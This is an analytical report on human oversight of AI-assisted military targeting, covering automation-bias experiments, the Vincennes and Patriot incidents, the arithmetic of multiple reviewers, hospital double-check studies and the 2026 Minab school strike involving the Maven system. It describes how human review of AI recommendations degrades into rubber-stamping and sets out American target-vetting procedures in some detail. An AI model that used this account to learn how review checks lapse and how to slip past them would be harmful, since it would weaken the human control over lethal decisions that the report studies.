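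### Cadets against civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0%. Both percentages include rounds in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

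Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and they conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce algorithm aversion. That conclusion is much less secure. The advice was correct in only about half the rounds, so 45% would mean that people rejected nine-tenths of the correct advice they received. The scoring probably explains this. Participants counted as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it, so someone who had correctly answered "enemy", heard the adviser agree and kept the answer seems to have counted as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

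The experiment could not measure errors of omission either, because participants had to judge every aircraft before they heard any advice.

### Simulated drone strikes

Participants deferred even more in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). On each trial, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The experimenters had shown them images of children and of the damage from a drone strike beforehand, so that they would take the task seriously. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that its advice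 was random.

| | Students, with a humanoid robot in the room or on a screen | Adults online, with one of three virtual robots |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

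Accuracy fell because most participants' first answers were right, so the robot, which contradicted them at random, was usually wrong when it did. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. A reviewer who gains confidence this way may see less need for another check.

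The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65.1% of those with a machine that gave its verdict in a text box. A plain display is therefore unlikely to prevent much overreliance. Participants were less likely to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they followed bad advice to strike less often than bad advice to hold fire.

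Making analysts record their own judgement before they see the machine's may not stop them from deferring to it. Participants in these experiments recorded theirs first and still gave way in most disagreements. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request, but the evidence they cite for such measures comes from a study of planning healthy meals.

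The participants could not check the robot's claim because the symbol had disappeared and they had only their memory of it. Before the advice, their confidence averaged about 55 out of 100. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare the picture with a guide, which may explain part of the difference in deference. An officer who sees only a score is closer to Holbrook's participants than an officer who can open the original image is. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed in many ways, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real targeting. None of their participants took part as military personnel.

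### What officers say and what cadets do

Senior officers describe themselves as more selective about which AI systems they trust. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each rated their trust in nine imaginary AI systems with randomly varied features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The number of civilian deaths affected trust most, lowering it to 0.47 for the systems that caused the most deaths.

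These answers count against the idea that officers trust any machine their superiors give them. But the survey measured attitudes, and officers may not act on those in a crisis. Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep that officers would experience in a real crisis.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. They then had to choose between saving soldiers and saving civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended sacrificing the civilians to minimise total deaths, 30 cadets changed their choice. The robot persuaded 49% of its cadets and the human 48%. When the adviser then recommended protecting the civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

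The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes were not errors. They suggest that whichever recommendation people hear last can sway them. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values at the same time. A targeting tool could do this by showing the case for waiting beside the case for attacking.

Neither study had serving officers decide under time pressure whether to accept advice about a target. Air Force crews used AI tools under stress in the DASH trials, but the published results cover speed and plan quality, not how often crews accepted bad advice.

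### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Two wartime disasters show why neither "trust the machine more" nor "trust it less" is good general advice for crews. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military traffic. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the crew misread data from the ship's Aegis combat system and concluded that the plane was descending at the speed of a fighter. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired, and they destroyed the airliner.

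Kahn and colleagues count this as algorithm aversion, because in their account Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The official inquiry's findings fit that description less well, because misreading a number is different from deciding to distrust it. The display may also have contributed. According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American jet that was descending elsewhere. When Rogers asked about the old number, the answer he received correctly described the jet instead of the airliner.

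The misreading was probably not the only cause. *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* (Los Angeles Times) reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Rogers already had permission to fire when a crew member reported the descent. Rogers fired 20 to 30 seconds after that report. Crowe also said that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight (*Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Los Angeles Times). The crew was thus treating an unidentified aircraft as hostile until proven otherwise. *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* (Los Angeles Times) cites officials who said that radars on two nearby American frigates showed the plane flying level or climbing. Comparing the ships' data might have exposed the mistake, if anyone had found the time.

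During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries mistook one British and one American fighter for enemies and shot them down, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. After a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, the fighter bombed a radar. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which is consistent with two friendly aircraft and nine Iraqi missiles.

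This time the crews relied on the machine too much. A Pentagon task force, quoted in MIT Technology Review, found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the system. According to an Army briefing, officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened (Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003)). Automation bias in individual operators only partly explains the overreliance, because they were doing what the Army had taught them. Kahn and colleagues draw the same distinction, holding senior leaders responsible for overreliance when procedures call for more trust in a tool than its accuracy warrants.

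*Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that Army researchers recommended more effective operator control and more expert crews. Greater distrust of the software might have saved the three airmen, but it would not have helped the passengers of Flight 655, who needed the crew to read the ship's data correctly and believe it.

### Training, labels and time limits

The cadets' low error rate is encouraging evidence for training, but it does not prove that training works. Cadets scored nearly twice as high as civilians on AI knowledge, and more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while civilians tended to agree. But when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for these differences, neither AI background nor attitudes predicted who would follow wrong advice, and only being in the West Point group did. The cause might be military training, the kind of person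 who enters the academy, or greater effort on the task.

The civilians also came from nine countries and answered in 2022, while the cadets answered in 2025, when AI tools were more familiar. All the cadets were volunteers, and 293 of the 529 invited did not complete the survey. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, still thinks that training to reduce automation bias could be effective. But he told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

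A force could test this by training a randomly chosen half of its analysts first and comparing how many planted errors each half accepts.

The evidence on labels is stronger because the experimenters randomly described advisers as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time after advice from advisers labelled as extensively tested and 4.6% after advice from those labelled as still in testing. Among the 702 civilians, the label made almost no difference (11.7% against 11.4%), and in the full survey of 9,000, the "extensively tested" label raised switching on AI advice by 1.7 percentage points. The cadets' percentages call for some caution because the overall switching rates in the paper's summary tables are about twice those in its text.

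Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was, by design, wrong equally often under both labels, so the cadets were responding to a description unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. Relying on a label is sensible when it is honest, but an exaggerated one could lead trained officers to accept more wrong targets. The tool's measured error rate in the current conditions, such as snow, should be a better guide than "well tested", though these experiments did not try providing one.

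Time limits are the least understood of the three. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers on AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them less time, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so any of these could explain the increase. The error rates for cadets and civilians come only from the easier rounds. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time for their final decision and still deferred to random advice in most disagreements, so removing a deadline does not by itself stop people from deferring.

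To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to show officers the same images and the same wrong advice, and randomly give them 10 seconds, 1 minute or 10 minutes. They would also need to vary whether the officers could consult a second source, such as another ship's radar. A headquarters could then judge whether 10 more minutes of review would prevent enough errors to be worth the delay, and whether the extra time would help at all when the reviewer has nothing new to look at.

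## Do several human reviews catch a tool's mistakes?

Extra reviewers catch many more mistakes if each consults different evidence, but hardly any more if they all read the same faulty record. American forces put a planned target through several checks, but commanders may skip target vetting, the one meant mainly to test whether the intelligence is accurate.

### The checks on an American target

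The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) describes how a planned target gets from nomination to the commander's list. The table also includes the civilian harm estimate, which staff make when they match a weapon to the target.

| Check | Question | Required? | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control | Is the file complete and properly documented? | Yes | Varies |
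| Target vetting | Is the intelligence behind the target accurate? | No | 10 working days, or 48 hours if expedited |
| Legal advice | Would an attack comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement? | Yes, as part of validation | Varies |
| Validation | Does the target serve the commander's aims, and is it lawful? | Yes | Varies |
| Estimate of civilian harm | What could an attack do to people and buildings nearby? | Standard for conventional lethal weapons | Varies |
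| Commander's approval | Should the force attack this target now? | Yes, but the commander may delegate it | Varies |

For vetting, a headquarters sends the file to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Each votes on whether the person or place does what the file claims, based on its own kind of intelligence. An agency with no evidence of its own must abstain so that it does not appear to confirm the claim. The four votes may therefore be one agreement and three abstentions. If an agency does not reply, staff must tell the officer who validates the target that its vote is missing.

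The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe skipping this vetting as "not recommended" and warn that it may significantly increase the commander's risk. But since 2018, American doctrine has reserved vetting for targets that a force could easily mistake for something else or that civilians may also use, because the agencies cannot vet everything. The agencies' votes do not bind the commander. It is unclear whether Central Command asked for vetting before it attacked Iran, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

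A vetting session should cover about 20 targets, so the roughly 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day would have filled about 50 sessions. At one session per working day, a headquarters could have submitted them all in ten weeks, which is feasible in a campaign that took months to prepare. Even the 48-hour procedure is too slow for a truck that may drive off in ten minutes.

The other reviewers mostly accept the description in the file. If it describes a school as a barracks, a lawyer can correctly apply the law to that description and advise that the building is a lawful target. The officer who estimates civilian harm may then count the houses next door but not the pupils inside. If the estimate exceeds the limit for the region, the decision goes up to the defence secretary or the president, who may be reading the same wrong description.

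Each command also has to limit the age of the intelligence behind its targets. When the intelligence on a target is older than the limit, the target should come off the list until staff have vetted and validated it again. Before that limit is reached, the Joint Chiefs want a new vetting only if someone has observed a significant change in what the target does, so a change that nobody observes won't prompt one.

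### How many mistakes survive

Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of wrong targets. If their misses are independent, a mistake gets past three reviewers with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But reviewers who use the same bad source will all miss the mistakes it contains. If *c* is the share of mistakes that no reviewer can see for this reason, *m* the probability that a reviewer misses any other mistake, and *k* the number of reviewers, the share of mistakes that survives is

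*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*^*k*

The table uses *m* = 0.3.

| Reviewers | Mistakes that survive if *c* = 0 | Mistakes that survive if *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 44% |
| 2 | 9% | 27% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20% |

When a fifth of the mistakes come from a shared source (*c* = 0.2), 22% of mistakes get past three reviewers, and adding two more reviewers lowers that share by only two percentage points. Giving the three reviewers better sources, so that *c* falls to 0.1, would lower it to 12%.

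The formula also assumes that every reviewer is looking for the same mistake. Suppose a file goes to an analyst, a lawyer and an operations officer, and only the analyst checks what the building is used for. Then 30% of mistakes about its use remain after all three have signed the file, even if the sources are good.

### Rejected targets and staff hours

Reviewers also reject real targets. If three reviewers each independently reject 10% of real targets by mistake, and any one of them can block a strike, all three approve only 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The rejected 27% may include a launcher that later fires at a base.

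A headquarters could instead require two approvals out of three. About 97% of real targets would then pass, but so would 22% of the mistakes that reviewers can see, compared with 2.7% when all three must approve. Asking for more evidence is usually better than discarding a disputed target or outvoting the person who doubts it. The Joint Chiefs already require staff to return a file that fails quality control, with detailed reasons. For a building, this delays the decision by some days, but a launcher may be gone by then.

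Reviewing 1,000 targets a day three times each, at 20 minutes per review, takes 1,000 working hours a day, or about 83 people working 12-hour shifts without breaks. Running the three reviews in parallel cuts the delay for each target from an hour to 20 minutes but doesn't reduce the total working hours.

Parallel review can take more labour than sequential review, where the other two reviewers don't have to check a target that the first has rejected. If 50 of the 1,000 targets are wrong and the reviewers err at the rates above, sequential review takes about 12% fewer hours. But the second and third reviewers then know that a colleague has already approved the target, which may make them less careful.

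If a force added all 83 to a 20-person targeting cell like the 18th Airborne Corps', the cell would still have only about a twentieth of the staff used in 2003. The comparison is rough, partly because the corps' cell presumably did some checking of its own, but it suggests that a force could assign some of the staff freed by the software to review.

Finding qualified people may be harder than paying for them. Shanahan, Project Maven's former head, described targeting as a career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. According to The Decoder, he said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

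### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals offer much of the evidence on whether a second person helps, because many require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that two checkers do better than one. Only three studies were of good quality. One linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 examined whether double checks reduced harm to patients.

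One reason may be that the second check is rarely independent. Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,000 doses in an Australian children's hospital (*Outdated, overused and ineffective*, 2026). The rules required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses, but nurses did one for only 36. In nearly all the other cases, one nurse told the other something about what she was about to check, such as the name of the drug, so the second nurse was more likely to see what she expected. The team counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, and found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one.

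Where the rules let nurses decide whether to ask for a second check, the error rate was 29 per 100 doses when they asked for one and 37 when they did not. Nurses may be good at recognising when they need help. But the checks were not randomly assigned, and nurses who ask for one may also be more careful in other ways.

Westbrook's team then tested truly independent checks in a randomised trial with 82 nurses and planted errors. A nurse working alone caught 66% of the errors, and a pair caught 78%. If the two nurses' misses had been independent, the pair would have caught about 89%. Only experienced nurses benefited from pairing, with their detection rate rising from 63% to 83%. Nurses with less than five years' experience did no better in pairs, and caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers. Westbrook attributes this to social loafing, the tendency to make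 less effort when others share the task.

The trial's averages fit the formula if *c* is about 0.2 and *m* is about 0.17. Here *c* covers anything that makes both nurses miss the same error, including loafing and errors that are hard for everyone. With these rough values, a third nurse would raise detection from 78% to only about 80%.

Other studies have mixed results. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that, in a simulation, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses told to double-check caught a planted error, compared with 2 of 22 in the single-check group. The double check helped, but two-thirds of the pairs still missed the error. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) studied a children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for most high-risk drugs, and found no change in errors or harm. According to Patient Safety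 Solutions, the data covered almost 38,000 doses, and a double check took 9.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 for a single check. The study compared two periods, so something else may have improved in the meantime.

Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, defends independent double checks if hospitals use them judiciously. It cites a 2001 experiment in which double checks caught 95% of the errors that researchers had planted in medication carts and pharmacy orders, regardless of workload or time on shift. Two people evidently can catch most mistakes, but requiring a second check does not ensure that they will.

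None of these studies involved military targets. A nurse can compare the drug with the prescription, whereas a target reviewer may have no reliable record of who uses a building, so military reviewers could do worse. They could also do better, because an intelligence agency normally has ten working days for a vetting request, while nurses check many doses a shift amid constant interruptions.

### When review becomes a formality

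In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The worry is that people will sign without checking. If reviewers took 20 seconds per target, as some Israeli officers said they did with Lavender's names, three reviews of 1,000 targets would take less than 17 hours. Two people could do the work of 83, and every target would still have three approvals on file.

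A high approval rate does not show whether reviewers are checking carefully. If only five of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, careful and careless reviewers will both approve almost all of them.

Hospital studies give some idea of how a second check can become a formality. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip or rush the second check when they are busy or interrupted, when no colleague is free, or when they think the risk is low. In one British hospital, nurses carried out most steps of the check more than 90% of the time, but independently checked the dose calculation, probably the step that demands the most thought, less than a third of the time. Junior nurses were also reluctant to challenge senior ones, and military rank could well make this worse.

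Giving reviewers separate sources would do the most to help them catch a tool's mistakes. One reviewer might work from last week's satellite images without seeing the tool's label, while another looks for the address in public records. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have proposed automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps and flagging conflicts for a person to examine. Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the strike on the school in Minab, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An automated check adds little if it uses the same database as the people who nominated the target.

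Reviewers also need the authority to stop a strike. Under the American rules, the commander can attack a target even if an agency votes against it. A stronger rule would put a planned target on hold after any vote against it, until staff resolve the dispute or the commander overrides the vote in writing. But reviewers who may be blamed for a wrongful strike, but not for a launcher that escapes, have a reason to refuse too often. Each additional veto also increases the number of real targets lost. The rule therefore suits buildings better than launchers about to fire.

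Planted errors are useful in trials of a new tool and can also show later whether reviewers are still paying attention, but a headquarters needs a fair number of them. If reviewers miss 6 out of 20, their true miss rate could be between 12% and 54%, whereas 30 misses out of 100 narrow the range to between 21% and 40%. Some of the planted files should be consistent throughout but wrong about the building, so that a reviewer can notice the error only by opening a recent image. Without such files, the test measures *m* but does not measure *c*.

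A force that tests reviewers with planted targets has to make sure that nobody attacks one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow test lists only on separate exercise servers, not in the live target database. But reviewers who know they are in an exercise may try harder than usual. A force could instead show planted files on the reviewers' normal screens and keep those files out of the database commanders use to choose targets.

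Few headquarters could review every target this thoroughly. One with 1,000 targets could give 200 of them three one-hour reviews based on separate sources, and the other 800 a single 20-minute review. That would take 867 hours, compared with 1,000 hours to give every target three 20-minute reviews. Choosing the 200 is difficult because a school that the database lists as a barracks looks like an easy case. Staff should therefore choose using factors that do not depend on the label, such as the age of the record and the number of homes nearby.

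## Why did human review not prevent the Minab school strike?

Human review failed at Minab mainly because the official American target record still described the school as a military building. An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the target database, and later reviewers did not correct the entry. Commanders also reportedly ignored warnings that their target data were old. Most of this account comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor.

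### The strike and the inquiry

On Saturday 28 February 2026, a school day in Iran and the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in the south of the country. The strike came at about 10:45 a.m., according to the provincial governor, cited in the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present and that three missiles hit. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article that retells a Bloomberg investigation, reports two missiles.

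Estimates of the dead range from 156 to 182. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children, and a United Nations mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer gave at least 175 in March. Iranian state media reported the highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. But Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cites Iran for a total of at least 168 people, most of them pupils. Some of the spread may therefore come from 168 being used both for the number of children killed and for the total.

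President Trump at first blamed Iran. By 11 March, American investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible, two officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). A general from outside Central Command then led a formal inquiry and, according to members of Congress, submitted a first version of the report in April. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that advisers to Defence Secretary Hegseth had told staff to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections. The closest to an official admission is Admiral Cooper's testimony that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

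### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Its conversion into a walled-off school appears to date from between 2013 and 2016, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The compound's four guard posts had also gone by 2016. Minab's mayor says the military left the whole site about 15 years before the strike, according to doc.surf's *2026 Minab school attack*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The mayor has an interest in saying so, but the changes to the school itself were visible in satellite images. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, all present years before the attack.

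According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, the analyst's 2019 note had no effect because at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Outdated data were already a problem before the war with Iran. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data were sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

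Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The Democratic senator Kaine (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". A former senior defence official described a looser practice to reporters, in which specialists choose a target years in advance and nobody may look at it again until a commander considers a strike. Both descriptions could be true if the revalidations renewed the entry without anyone examining the building again.

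According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the images behind the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. But The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the walls and entrances appeared in 2015 and 2016 and the play area by 2017. If these dates are right, even the old images showed signs of a school, so their age cannot be the whole explanation. Reviewers may not have looked closely, or they may have seen a wall and a sports pitch without suspecting a school, since military bases have those too.

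The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the data, had concentrated on Iran's missiles, and on China and North Korea, rather than on Iran's navy, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of the New York Times report. Trump then made the navy a leading target of the war, so strikes were based partly on records that analysts had had little reason to update for years.

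### The warnings and the last checks

Three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets still went onto a strike list shortly before the war, according to *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026). Two of the sources said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

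According to CNN's sources, these warnings covered the target list in general and did not single out the school. A commander told that hundreds of records are old knows that some may be wrong, but not which ones. The only remedy is to recheck them all or postpone strikes on the targets that staff cannot recheck in time. A message such as "an analyst thinks this building is now a school" would have been much harder to ignore, but that message was in the other tool.

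Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not publicly known whether that review included target vetting, an optional check by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting would be unthinkable for the first day of a new campaign. But CNN reported that officers received messages asking for new vetting, which suggests that the agencies had not just completed it.

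The two possibilities call for different remedies. If commanders skipped vetting, a rule requiring it for planned targets might have saved the school. If four agencies examined the target and none objected, that rule would have changed nothing, and the fault lies in how the agencies vet targets. If the school's record was older than Central Command's limit on the age of intelligence, staff should already have removed the target from the list.

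Human reviewers normally have one more chance to catch a mistake when they look over targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If they notice something odd, they usually ask for a computer-vision check, in which software compares satellite images pixel by pixel and marks any changes. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one at Minab. The weakness of this procedure is that the software, which is good at finding changes, runs only after a person becomes suspicious. A reviewer with the old description and no earlier image for comparison had little reason to suspect a mistake.

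### What part did Maven play?

According to CSIS, the Maven Smart System helped American forces strike their targets on the first day. The school was one of the sites they hit, but this does not show what the software did with that target. The best source on that question is the inquiry, which has not been published.

The more specific claims come from unnamed officials. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. "Recommended" could mean that a vision model mistook the school for a naval building in an image, or that the platform gave a high ranking to an entry that had been on the target list for years. The second reading fits the rest of the evidence better, because the wrong description was already in the database. In that case, Maven passed on an old human error and perhaps made it look more current than it was.

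Chennamkulath recounts that officials also told Bloomberg that investigators had identified "heavy reliance" on AI-enabled systems as one of several failures. In Erfan's retelling, staff used the software for work that had previously taken human analysts hours. The reporting does not establish how the analysts had spent those hours. If they had been looking at recent images, some of the time was saved by cutting back a safeguard, but if they had been copying data from one system to another, which Maven also does, speeding up the work did no harm.

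Other claims are inferences. msukhareva, who writes the newsletter *AI Realist*, argues that the number of targets in the opening hours is evidence of AI-assisted targeting. The number reasonably supports the view that American forces used AI somewhere in the campaign, which Cooper has confirmed. But staff had spent months preparing hundreds of the first day's targets, so it is poor evidence that a model misclassified this building.

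Early speculation centred on Claude, the language model built into Maven. According to the New York Times report, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* adds that the attack may not have involved Maven's Claude-powered tools. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since American procedure requires it, but an officer's approval does not show how carefully anyone had checked the target.

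### Old data or haste?

Albergotti, writing 18 days after the strike, blames people and their records. Former military officers and others familiar with the campaign told him that intelligence staff failed to recognise changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or never added it to the database. Officials quoted in March by The New York Times (2026) also thought human error was a more likely cause than AI. The building had become a school by 2016, a year before Project Maven existed, so the software cannot have created the original error.

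Albergotti goes further and suggests that AI would have been unlikely to make such a mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can. That is plausible for a system that compares every target with recent images and public records. But American forces had Maven in February, with feeds from well over a hundred sources, and still struck the school. Nobody had set up that comparison, so access to the information did not help.

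Later reports from Bloomberg and CNN emphasized haste more. Bloomberg's sources described compressed timelines as well as the outdated intelligence, and CNN's described commanders in a hurry. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, calls AI's part in the strike unclear but notes the concern that errors become more likely as the time for human review shrinks. Feldstein, the former deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that when machines do so much of the work of combining intelligence, a design flaw can easily have outsized effects.

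An outdated database can also cause more deaths in a larger campaign, even if the software works correctly. Suppose one in every 1,000 buildings on a target list has become a school or clinic since it was listed. A force that strikes 100 buildings from the list has about a 10% chance of hitting at least one of these, and the chance rises to about 63% if it strikes 1,000. CSIS describes the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is hard to reconcile with Cooper's comparison, which puts the opening at less than twice the scale of the 2003 attack on Iraq. But even doubling the number of strikes doubles the expected number of such mistakes unless the checks also improve.

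The two explanations are compatible. Outdated data explain why the school was on the list in 2026, and haste, if CNN's sources are right, helps to explain why nobody removed it in the last weeks before the war. The evidence for outdated data is considerably stronger, since satellite images confirm that the site had changed and every newsroom that has investigated the strike reports the outdated record. The evidence for haste consists of statements by a few unnamed people, some of whom may want to shift blame onto either the agencies that kept the database or the commanders who used it.

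### Would a slower process have caught the mistake?

Extra time alone would probably not have prevented the strike. The American military had about ten years after the conversion to correct the record, and staff reviewed the building more than once in that time. Reviewers with more time would still have had the same wrong description, which is the kind of shared error that *c* represents in the formula for several reviewers.

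The table compares some changes that Central Command could have made before the war. The last column is a judgement based on the reported facts.

| Change | New evidence for the reviewers | Would it have exposed the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much time with the same file | None | Very unlikely |
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | Each agency's own information | Probably, if one of them checked a recent image |
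| A recent satellite image beside an older one | The walls, entrances and playground | Very likely |
| A link between the analyst's tool and the target database | The note of 2019 | Probably, if somebody had to answer it |
| A search of public sources | The school's website and a business listing | Very likely |

Vetting would probably have caught the error, but this isn't certain, because one of the four agencies that vote is the DIA, which supplied the outdated information and would have relied on the same record when it voted. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was the most likely to catch the error, and officers are already expected to use its images when the DIA's data are old. But earlier reviewers had missed or failed to report the signs of a change of use in the images they had, so an analyst would have needed clear instructions to look for one.

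Comparing images takes fairly little time. At 15 minutes per target, ten analysts on 12-hour shifts could have checked all of the roughly 1,000 first-day targets in about two days, or 250 working hours. That nearly fits into the 24 to 48 hours when reviewers were already looking at the targets, and staff had months to do it earlier. The public search would have been even quicker. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and the school had photographs and years of activity online.

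Some of the checks would have raised further questions, and each question would have delayed a strike. If 50 of the 1,000 buildings had looked doubtful, the force could have struck the other 950 and left those 50 for a later day. Because the buildings were fixed, waiting would have sacrificed little military advantage, although a few might have held commanders or missiles that were gone by the next morning. Slowing down at Minab therefore makes much more sense as a way to gather new evidence on doubtful targets than as a general delay for every target.

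These criticisms are easier to make in hindsight. Reviewers in February did not know which of a thousand records was wrong, and any check would have had to work for every warehouse and radar station as well as for one school. But the warnings that CNN describes gave commanders a reason to check the list before anyone knew about Minab. Shanahan, who led Project Maven and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its users' failings, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

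### The changes made since

Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so do not get them. After the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World, which summarises a Bloomberg report of September 2026. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistent records, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also receive more open-source information about civilian activity near a target. Planned targets must go through stricter review and refresh procedures before anyone authorises a strike.

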